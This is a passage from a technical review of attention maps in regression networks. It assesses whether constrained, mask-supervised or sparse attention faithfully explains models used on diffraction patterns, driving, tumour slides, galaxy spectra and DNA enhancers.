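Both networks predicted accurately in both tasks, and the constrained one had slightly less scatter for conductivity.

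Of the properties of the {220} peak that Raghavan and colleagues measured, its angle had the strongest correlation with conductivity. The correlation was still modest, at 0.32 by Pearson's coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits, and 0.44 by Spearman's, which compares rankings. A straight line would explain only about 10% of the variance in conductivity. The real relationship may be somewhat stronger than that, because the angle's estimated effect was highest in the middle of its range and fell at both ends. Raghavan and colleagues don't give the same correlations for the other peaks, so it isn't clear that {220} is special.

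The map did lead them back to an earlier study of the same film, where they noticed something they had missed. The angle of the {220} peak varied with a distortion of the crystal and with the local conductivity. They present the distortion as a hypothesis, since the orientation of the crystals might also shift the peak. The map was useful for choosing what to measure next, but it doesn't establish what causes the conductivity.

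### A different model

A network trained with attention constraints is a different model from one trained without them, so its cleaner map doesn't explain the plain network. In the diffraction results, the SHAP values for the plain network were as spread out as its attention, which suggests that it used most of the peaks. Using many peaks can help the network estimate the angle of one, because the peaks tend to shift together when the composition changes. The constrained network relied mostly on the second peak, so using its map to explain the plain network would wrongly suggest that the plain network did too.

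The artificial spectra count against this worry, but only for that case. There, the SHAP values of both networks pointed to the third peak, so the constrained map happened to describe the plain network as well. The attention maps alone could not have shown this.

For a network already in use, cleaning up the attention map is safer than changing the network. Chung and Laletin (2026) do this for vision transformers in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*. They feed the trained model random noise with the same average colour and spread as the photograph, and use the resulting attention weights as a baseline for the real map. They then set to zero any weight that noise could easily have produced. The cleaned map still comes from the original network. However, a weight can be far above the noise and have no effect on the output, so the cleaned map needs the same tests as an uncleaned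 one.

Smoothness may also make a map look right without making it faithful. People expect a peak or an object to appear as one connected region, so they find a smooth map more plausible whatever the network does. In *Sm* (2024), smoother attention helped medical image classifiers pick out the patches that experts had labelled positive, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

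The agreement between SHAP and attention in the constrained networks is the best evidence against this second worry. SHAP works by varying the input, so smoothing the attention weights wouldn't automatically smooth the SHAP values or move them to another peak. This evidence is strongest for the artificial spectra. Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that on the diffraction data, SHAP can divide credit ambiguously between peaks that vary together. They also compare the two kinds of map by plotting them, without masking any peaks. They could have checked directly by replacing the {220} region with its average over the film, and then doing the same for each of the other peaks.

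Another option is to penalise the quantity that determines the output. *Functional Attentive Interpretable Regression* puts its sparsity and smoothness penalties on the regression coefficients, which multiply the input directly, rather than on the attention weights. If a coefficient is zero, that part of the input has no effect on the prediction. In a network with a linear readout, the nearest equivalent would be to penalise the contributions $a_i c_i$. Raising the readout number in the shadow example would then no longer avoid the penalty, but the convolutions could still carry information between positions.

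### Supervision with masks

If someone has already outlined the important objects in the training images, the loss can reward maps that match the outlines. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, did this with Grad-CAM maps, not attention weights. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(\bar{H}_{\text{out}} - \bar{H}_{\text{in}})$$

where $\bar{H}_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\text{out}}$ are the map's average brightness inside and outside the object.

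They trained six image classifiers on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of 37 pet breeds and photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Three are convolutional, two are transformers and one is a mixture. The table gives the convolutional networks' results on the pet photographs, including how much the maps overlap with the animals' outlines.

| Network | Overlap, plain | Overlap, with masks | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with masks |
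| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 10.8% | 67.2% | 73.9% | 78.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.8% | 71.3% | 83.4% | 85.6% |

The higher overlap is expected because the loss directly rewards it. Hundal and colleagues measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests. The area under the deletion curve was 13.6% lower than with plain training, and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher. Both changes are improvements. These figures pool all six classifiers, so they don't show how much the convolutional ones improved.

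The abstract reports that faithfulness improved by over 35%, but the comparison is with networks whose reference regions came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Those regions were often fragmented or in the wrong place. On the pet photographs, the CLIP-guided ResNet-18 had an overlap of 2.5%, worse than with no guidance.

Even the 13.6% may not be entirely due to better maps. Masking with a map trained to cover the whole animal removes the whole animal, which would hurt almost any pet classifier. Hundal and colleagues could have checked this by using the mask-trained network's map to mask the plain network's input. If the plain network's confidence had fallen just as fast, the map would be good at locating the animal but would not specifically explain the network it came from.

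The gain in accuracy is also poor evidence that the network learned to look in the right place, because CLIP guidance gave similar accuracy overall even though its regions were poor. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises the general concern that training explanations to match human annotations can make them look better without improving how the model decides. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025), which deals with text, accepts that attention is a weak guide to how a model reaches its prediction. It argues that if many maps are compatible with the same prediction, one may as well choose a plausible one. This is reasonable if the map is meant to help a reader find the relevant passage, but not if an engineer uses it to look for faults in the model.

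In the part of *CAMAL* closest to regression, Hundal and colleagues trained agents with a five-layer convolutional network to play four scenarios in the video game Doom. They supervised the map for a number the network predicts, its estimate of future reward. The maps overlapped more with the relevant objects, but the improvement in the agents' scores was not statistically significant. Hundal and colleagues did not run a deletion or insertion test, so there is no evidence that these maps are faithful.

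### Masks for a driving network

*Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied mask supervision to real attention weights in a regression model. A ResNet turns images from three cameras into feature maps, four self-attention layers combine them, and the network averages the result over all positions to predict steering and acceleration. The masks mark vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders in a driving simulator. Training adds a loss that measures how much the last layer's attention, averaged over heads and queries, differs from the mask.

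Training the attention greatly improved driving when data was scarce. With four hours of training data, the share of routes completed without a crash or a time-out rose from 16% to 65%. With 14 hours it rose from 41% to 79%, or to 71% when the masks contained realistic errors. With 55 hours and a harder set of roads, completion rose only from 70% to 73%, though the cars committed fewer infractions.

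Such a large change in driving means the masks affected more than the appearance of the map. But Porres and colleagues judged the maps only by eye. Standard self-attention layers have skip connections, so information about a shadow or a building could still reach the steering output while the attention stayed on the lane markings. Blacking out everything outside the masks and measuring the change in steering would show how much the output depends on that information.

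The masks also reflect assumptions about what a driver should look at. If a steering network has learned to use a helpful cue that nobody outlined, such as the texture of the verge, this loss removes the cue from the map but may not stop the network from using it. An engineer looking for unexpected behaviour would probably prefer an unsupervised map.

### Sparsity and coverage

Sparsemax is an alternative to softmax that can give a position zero weight. Its weights are the set of non-negative numbers summing to one that is closest to the scores. In the four-position example with scores of 1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, while softmax gives 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10.

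*The Explanation Game* (2020) argues for such attention in text classifiers because the words with non-zero weights form the explanation, and the mechanism that selects them also affects the decision. A weight of exactly zero rules out the trick in the shadow example, because no readout number can make up for it.

A sparse attention map doesn't rule out that the network uses information from elsewhere in the image. In the driving network, each position can depend on 61×61 pixels, so six well-placed positions out of 200 are enough to cover the entire image. The network could therefore use every pixel even if 97% of the attention weights were zero. Non-overlapping convolutions would prevent this.

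Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found signs of this problem in text classifiers. The attention weights tracked the importance of the hidden vectors better than the importance of the words. On film reviews, making the attention sparser weakened its correlation with word importance. They suggest that sparsity may push information into other hidden vectors. They also acknowledge a contrary result from 2020, in which sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

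In *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020) trained a model to answer questions about photographs, using sparsemax with an added term that encourages neighbouring cells of a convolutional feature map to have similar attention weights. Its accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 70.6% for softmax and 70.4% for sparsemax alone. The rank correlation between the attention weights and where people looked for the answer rose from 0.33 with softmax to 0.37. They take this as a sign of better interpretability, but the correlation measures how plausible the maps are to people, not how accurately they show what the model used.

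Coverage penalties do the opposite and encourage attention to spread over everything relevant. Kim and Canny used such a penalty, and *CAMAL* applies the same idea by rewarding brightness inside the object. Without that reward, a blank map would satisfy the loss. Hundal and colleagues argue that a reliable classifier should use the whole object, though they acknowledge that others think part of it is enough. For steering, one clear lane line may be enough. A coverage penalty might teach the network to use both lines, which would help when one is worn away, or it might only brighten the second line on the map. Erasing the first line and checking whether the car still steers correctly would help show which had happened.

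### The cost in accuracy

Moderate constraints on attention often do little harm to performance, and they can improve it when training data is scarce, as in the driving experiments. Strong constraints can make the network discard useful evidence or average over irrelevant positions. Results also vary between models. Across four language models, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that attention regularisation improved average performance in only six to eight of 14 tasks.

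*CAMAL* needs one additional backward pass per batch, which increased training time by at most 5% for ResNet-18 but by between 30% and 73% for the other two convolutional networks. It adds no time after training.

An engineer can set the lowest accuracy she will accept instead of guessing the strength of a penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a transformer called SPARTAN whose training makes the attention as sparse as possible while keeping the prediction loss at the level of an unconstrained model. The same method could work for a steering network, with a limit on the error in degrees. Several settings would probably meet the limit, and she should use masking tests to choose between them, because the tidiest map may not be the one that best matches what the network uses.

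## Attention maps in scientific and medical regression

Papers that apply attention to scientific or medical data usually defend their maps without masking, by showing that the maps highlight what an expert would expect, such as the mucus in a tumour or a known line in a spectrum. This makes a map plausible, but scientists often want to draw a stronger conclusion from it, about the model or about nature. Whether they can depends on what else could have produced the same map.

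### Gene activity in tumour slides

Graziani and colleagues wanted to find where signs of a gene's activity appear on a slide of a colorectal tumour. Their activity measurements came from sequencing a whole piece of tissue, which gives one number per gene and no locations. The 774 slides, from 364 patients, show the tissue on either side of the sequenced piece.

One study trained a separate model for each of 45 genes. It trained only the attention step and the final layers, and the convolutional layers kept their ImageNet weights. On 82 test patients, the median percentage error was 65%, compared with 72% for an earlier method that gives more weight to patches with high predictions and 94% for always guessing the average.

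High activity of the gene MUC2 fills tissue with visible mucin, the main component of mucus, so pathologists know what to look for. On a slide from a tumour with high MUC2 activity, the model's patch predictions were high where the mucin was most visible, and the attention weights were concentrated in a few spots within those areas.

Most genes leave no such obvious trace, so Graziani and colleagues also used measurements of 969 single cells from the tumours of 11 patients. If two genes are active in the same cells, their separately trained models should attend to the same patches. The researchers averaged each gene's attention weights over its five cross-validation models and compared the averages.

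| Genes | Correlation in single cells | Correlation of attention weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUC2 and NRP2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| MUC2 and AOC3 | Not active together | 0.16 |
| MUC2 and COL8A2 | Not active together | 0.12 |

This comparison with single-cell data is a better check than looking at a heatmap, because the single-cell data were not used in training. The two low correlations matter as much as the high one, since all three would be high if every model attended to the densest tissue.

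However, the attention maps for MUC2 and NRP2 could also be similar because the activity of the two genes rises and falls together from patient to patient. The two models would then train on nearly the same targets with identical convolutional layers, so they would probably learn similar attention regardless of where in the tissue each gene is active. Comparing the attention correlations with the correlations between the training targets, over all 990 pairs of genes, would help separate these explanations. Measuring gene activity at many points on the same slide would help more.

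Graziani and colleagues also infer from the concentrated attention that the information sits in hotspots and isn't spread evenly over the slide. This doesn't follow, because if every patch carried the same information, the weights could concentrate on any few patches without changing the prediction.

The predicted gene activities were also used to identify tumours with a certain DNA-repair defect, as a further measure of the attention's quality. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour with the defect ranks above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the earlier method and 0.86 for real sequencing data. But more accurate gene predictions would raise this score whatever the attention map looked like.

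Since the model processes each patch separately, it would be easy to remove the most attended patches, rescale the other weights and record the change in the prediction. The evaluation doesn't include this test, although *xMIL* (2024) cites several studies in which attention heatmaps reflected a slide model's predictions only to a limited extent.

### A channel that follows a hydrogen line

*Autoencoding Galaxy Spectra I* (Melchior, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes SPENDER, an autoencoder trained on about 650,000 galaxy spectra. It compresses each spectrum to at most ten numbers and reconstructs the spectrum from them. Training minimises a squared error, so this is regression with thousands of outputs.

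Three convolutional layers turn a galaxy's 3,921 brightness values into 512 channels at 72 positions along the wavelength axis. Half of the channels hold values, and each is paired with a channel of scores from the other half. Each of the 256 pairs has its own softmax over the 72 positions, so every galaxy has 256 attention maps.

Melchior and colleagues expected each important spectral feature to have its own channel. They looked for the one that attends to the hydrogen-alpha line, light that hydrogen emits at about 6,565 ångströms and which indicates star formation. They couldn't pick out this channel from the raw weights, even in a galaxy where the line was strong. Surprisingly many channels attended to the red end of the spectrum, where most of the emission lines from Earth's night sky fall. Melchior and colleagues suggest that the network may need to locate sky lines to keep them out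 of its description of the galaxy.

A raw weight indicates where a channel looks, but not which of the thousands of outputs the channel affects. So they picked one output, the predicted height of the hydrogen-alpha line above its surroundings, and multiplied each weight by the gradient of that height with respect to the weight. If $h_{ci}$ is the value and $a_{ci}$ the weight in channel $c$ at position $i$, and $l$ is the predicted height, then

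$$a_{ci}\,\frac{\partial l}{\partial a_{ci}} = a_{ci}\,h_{ci}\,\frac{\partial l}{\partial e_c}, \qquad e_c = \sum_i a_{ci}h_{ci}$$

This is the contribution $a_i c_i$ from the steering example, but with the slope of the later layers for this galaxy in place of the fixed readout. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the products don't have to add up to the predicted height.

Channel 149 had the largest product, and its peak was at the position containing the line. The expansion of the universe stretches light from more distant galaxies to longer wavelengths. For one such galaxy, channel 149 again had the largest product, and its peak had moved with the line.

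That shift is the best evidence in the paper. Sky lines and the middle of the detector stay at the same observed wavelength however far away the galaxy is, so a channel that favoured a fixed wavelength would not have moved. The channel could still be responding to lines that shift together with hydrogen-alpha, such as the nitrogen lines on either side of it. Each position also shows only roughly which part of the spectrum the model used, because neighbouring positions are about 54 brightness values apart but each can depend on 1,208 of them, nearly a third of the spectrum.

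Melchior and colleagues also ordered six galaxies by their product for channel 149, and the hydrogen-alpha line grew steadily from first to last. The product is the channel's contribution to the predicted line and would normally grow with it, so this trend is less impressive than it looks.

The network can also predict lines outside the observed range, as it did for a pair of oxygen lines in one galaxy. It also handled glitches on top of important lines well. Melchior and colleagues think it uses many correlated features, including the overall shape of the spectrum. The predicted hydrogen-alpha line could therefore come partly from other parts of the spectrum. Replacing the line in the input with a smooth background and running the network again would show how much.

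Another version of the network also received the precision of each measurement as input. It reconstructed spectra essentially as well, but its attention weights corresponded much less to prominent lines and more to sky lines. The two networks were therefore about equally accurate, but an astronomer would find only the first one's attention map plausible.

### Finding enhancers in DNA

An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that raises the activity of a gene, sometimes from tens of thousands of letters away. Biologists can use CRISPR interference to suppress a candidate enhancer and measure whether the gene's activity changes. Enhancers are therefore a rare case where an attention map can be compared with known causes and not just expert opinion.

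*Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison with the model Enformer, which takes 196,608 letters of DNA as input. Seven convolutional blocks reduce these to 1,536 positions, each representing 128 letters. Then 11 self-attention layers, with eight heads each, exchange information between positions. The outputs include 5,313 kinds of measurement on human cells, among them gene activity in many cell types.

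They scored each pair of an enhancer and a gene in three ways, always over a window of 2,000 letters centred on the enhancer:

- Attention: average the weights over all layers and heads, take the row for the query at the start of the gene, and add up the weights in the window.
- Gradients: multiply the gradient of the gene's predicted activity by the input, and add up the absolute values in the window.
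- Simulated mutation: replace the window with random letters and record the absolute change in predicted activity.

The test data came from two experiments on more than 10,000 candidate enhancers in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. At almost all distances from the gene and with almost all kinds of score, Enformer was better than random scoring at ranking the enhancers that had proved to work above the others. It also did better than Basenji2, an earlier convolutional model that can't use DNA more than 20,000 letters from the gene. It did about as well as a specialised method that relies on laboratory measurements of the cells, even though Enformer reads only DNA.

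Attention was at a disadvantage, however, because all 5,313 outputs share the same attention layers, so an enhancer that works in blood cells but not in liver cells gets the same attention score for both. Gradients and simulated mutations are computed for a chosen output, so they can be specific to K562 cells. Avsec and colleagues found that scores specific to the cell type ranked the enhancers better than scores that weren't.

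Attention took less compute, so Enformer's developers also used it to test whether the model had learned about the boundaries that divide DNA into separate neighbourhoods. In 1,500 sequences centred on such a boundary, the model on average attended more to the centre and less to positions on the far side of it than in 1,500 other sequences. This fits the known biology, in which genes interact less across these boundaries.

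### The right place and the wrong size

These results suggest that Enformer uses enhancers, but a ranking can't show how much it uses them. If every predicted effect were five times too small, the ranking would be the same.

In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) shuffled the DNA letters of 522 enhancers that had worked in two experiments. Suppressing the median enhancer in the laboratory changed the gene's activity by about 20%, but shuffling it changed Enformer's prediction by about 4%. Finding half of the working enhancers requires counting predicted effects as small as 3%.

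They also hid the outer parts of the input. The outer two-thirds contains about a quarter of the known working enhancers, but it added only about 1% to the variation Enformer explained. Enformer reached about two-thirds of its full performance with only a window of 1,001 letters around the start of the gene.

Enformer was much better at promoters, the stretches of DNA where a gene's activity begins, than at enhancers. In an experiment that combined 1,000 promoters with 1,000 enhancers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured strength of the promoters and 0.14 with that of the enhancers. That experiment used small rings of DNA unlike anything in Enformer's training data, but the results on normal DNA suggest the same difference.

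Karollus and colleagues think the cause may be that the proportion of enhancer-like sequences that affect a given gene falls quickly with distance from it. If a model can't distinguish the ones that do, discounting them all would improve its predictions. They say their results don't contradict those of Avsec and colleagues, and this seems right, since Enformer often ranks the right enhancers highly even though they have little effect on its predictions.

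### Attention between genes

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tests whether attention in two transformers, scGPT and Geneformer, reveals which genes regulate which. These models have no convolutional layers, and each position is a gene rather than a place in an image. They learned general patterns of gene activity from millions of cells rather than learning to predict one number.

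The main test used experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time. For each suppressed gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention weight with it in Geneformer, then checked whether the genes whose activity changed came near the top. The alternative rankings used either the ordinary correlation between each gene's activity and that of the suppressed gene, or simple statistics of each gene: its average activity, its variance, and how often it goes undetected. The table gives AUROC values for K562 and for a line of retinal cells.

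| Ranking by | K562 cells | Retinal cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of each gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene statistics | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Gene statistics and attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene was suppressed, so it contains no information about regulation. It still did far better than attention, presumably because some genes show a measurable change in almost any experiment. Adding attention to the gene statistics changed the AUROC by −0.0004 in K562 cells and +0.0001 in retinal cells.

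Attention did better than correlation in the retinal cells, so reporting only this comparison would have made attention look good. Kendiukhov attributes the advantage to attention being a better proxy for the gene statistics. In another experiment, which boosted genes instead of suppressing them, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

Attention in one late layer agreed fairly well with a database of known regulatory links (AUROC 0.75), but the weights added nothing to the predictions.

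Kendiukhov also found that removing the 50 attention heads, out of 324, that best matched the database made no significant difference to the score, while removing 20 random heads slightly lowered it. This evidence is weaker than it appears. The baseline of 0.704 is the score of the attention weights in layer 13. If the test measured the same weights after each removal, removing heads from later layers could not have affected them. That would explain why removing all of layer 14 gave exactly the baseline score, and perhaps also why removing random heads, many of them in early layers, had more effect. The comparison with gene statistics doesn't have this problem.

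The same comparison is useful for a convolutional regression model, although the specific numbers don't apply to it. Before presenting an attention map as a discovery, a researcher can check whether it adds any information beyond a few simple quantities computed without a network. For the tumour slides, these might be the cell density and stain darkness in each patch.

### Agreement without understanding

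In the DNA data, a map could identify working enhancers better than chance from position alone. About three-quarters of the working enhancers lie in the central third of Enformer's input, while candidates overall are spread evenly. If there were ten failed candidates for every working one, as in one of the two experiments, and a map simply highlighted the central third, about 18% of the highlighted candidates would be working enhancers, compared with 4% of the rest. The map's AUROC would be about 0.71.

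Avsec and colleagues compared enhancers at similar distances to control for distance. The *CREaTor* model also predicts gene activity with attention. Adjusting its attention weights for distance raised their AUROC on 1,859 candidate enhancers from 0.834 to 0.843. The score for distance alone would have been a useful comparison.

The hydrogen-alpha line is often among the strongest in a galaxy's spectrum, so a network that attended to any strong line would often seem to have learned about star formation. It therefore helped that Raghavan and colleagues tested their diffraction network on a peak that wasn't the tallest. Karollus and colleagues found a less obvious version of this problem in Enformer. Scoring an enhancer by the absolute change in predicted activity favours highly active genes, and experiments find more working enhancers for those genes because small effects are easier to detect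 in them. Karollus and colleagues therefore consider the resulting scores somewhat inflated.

The expected region may also be correlated with whatever the network uses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that attention weights capture correlation, not causation, and are sensitive to the hospital, the stain and the scanner. If one hospital treats more mucinous tumours and also uses a paler stain, a network that relied on the stain could still produce a map centred on mucin. Comparing maps with regions drawn by experts wouldn't reveal this, but testing their stability across hospitals, stains and scanners might. The paper recommends both checks. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, add that attention weights can be unstable when several positions in a DNA sequence carry the same information. One training run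 might then highlight the expected position and the next a different one.

Expert knowledge also can't be used to judge an explanation map when experts have no particular expectation of what it should highlight. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared explanation methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. Two methods performed about equally well in masking tests but gave noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion, where a radiologist has no obvious region to compare them with.

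### Use, prediction and cause

A statement such as "the attention map shows that this region matters" can mean three things, each of which can be true without the others: the model uses the region, the region predicts the target, or the region causes the target.

Showing that a model uses a region requires a test such as masking. For DNA, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, describe removing a feature to test whether the model needs it, and inserting the feature into many random sequences to test whether it is enough on its own. Averaging over many sequences reduces the influence of accidental patterns in any one of them. The same could be done with galaxies, by erasing the hydrogen-alpha line from some spectra and adding an artificial one to others. Studies should report the size of the effect as well as the ranking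 and, where possible, compare it with a measured effect, as Karollus and colleagues did.

Researchers can test whether a region predicts the target without using the original model. They can train one new model on the region alone and another on everything else, then compare their errors on new samples. Retraining is a drawback when the aim is to explain an existing network, but it is appropriate here because the question is about the data. The new samples should include some from other hospitals or instruments, and none should have been used to produce the attention map that selected the region.

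*SpectraFM* (Koblischke and Bovy, 2024) reports that the wavelengths its transformer attends to carry physical information about the chemical composition of stars. This claim is about what the wavelengths can predict, and it would be true even if the transformer did not use them.

Showing that a region causes the target requires an experiment on the physical system. For enhancers, researchers can run one using CRISPR interference. For the tumour slides, the causal claim would be backwards even if the map were perfect, because MUC2 activity produces the mucin. For the diffraction patterns, researchers would have to make films that vary in crystal distortion but not in composition, then measure their thermal conductivity.

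Simulated mutations can't replace such experiments because they reveal only what the model has learned. Nagai and colleagues argue that models trained mainly on natural genomes tend to learn coarse statistical associations, and that even a sound explanation method may give misleading results if the model generalises poorly. They recommend also training on the results of perturbation experiments. So far, experiments dense enough to reveal detailed rules are feasible only at a few places in the genome.
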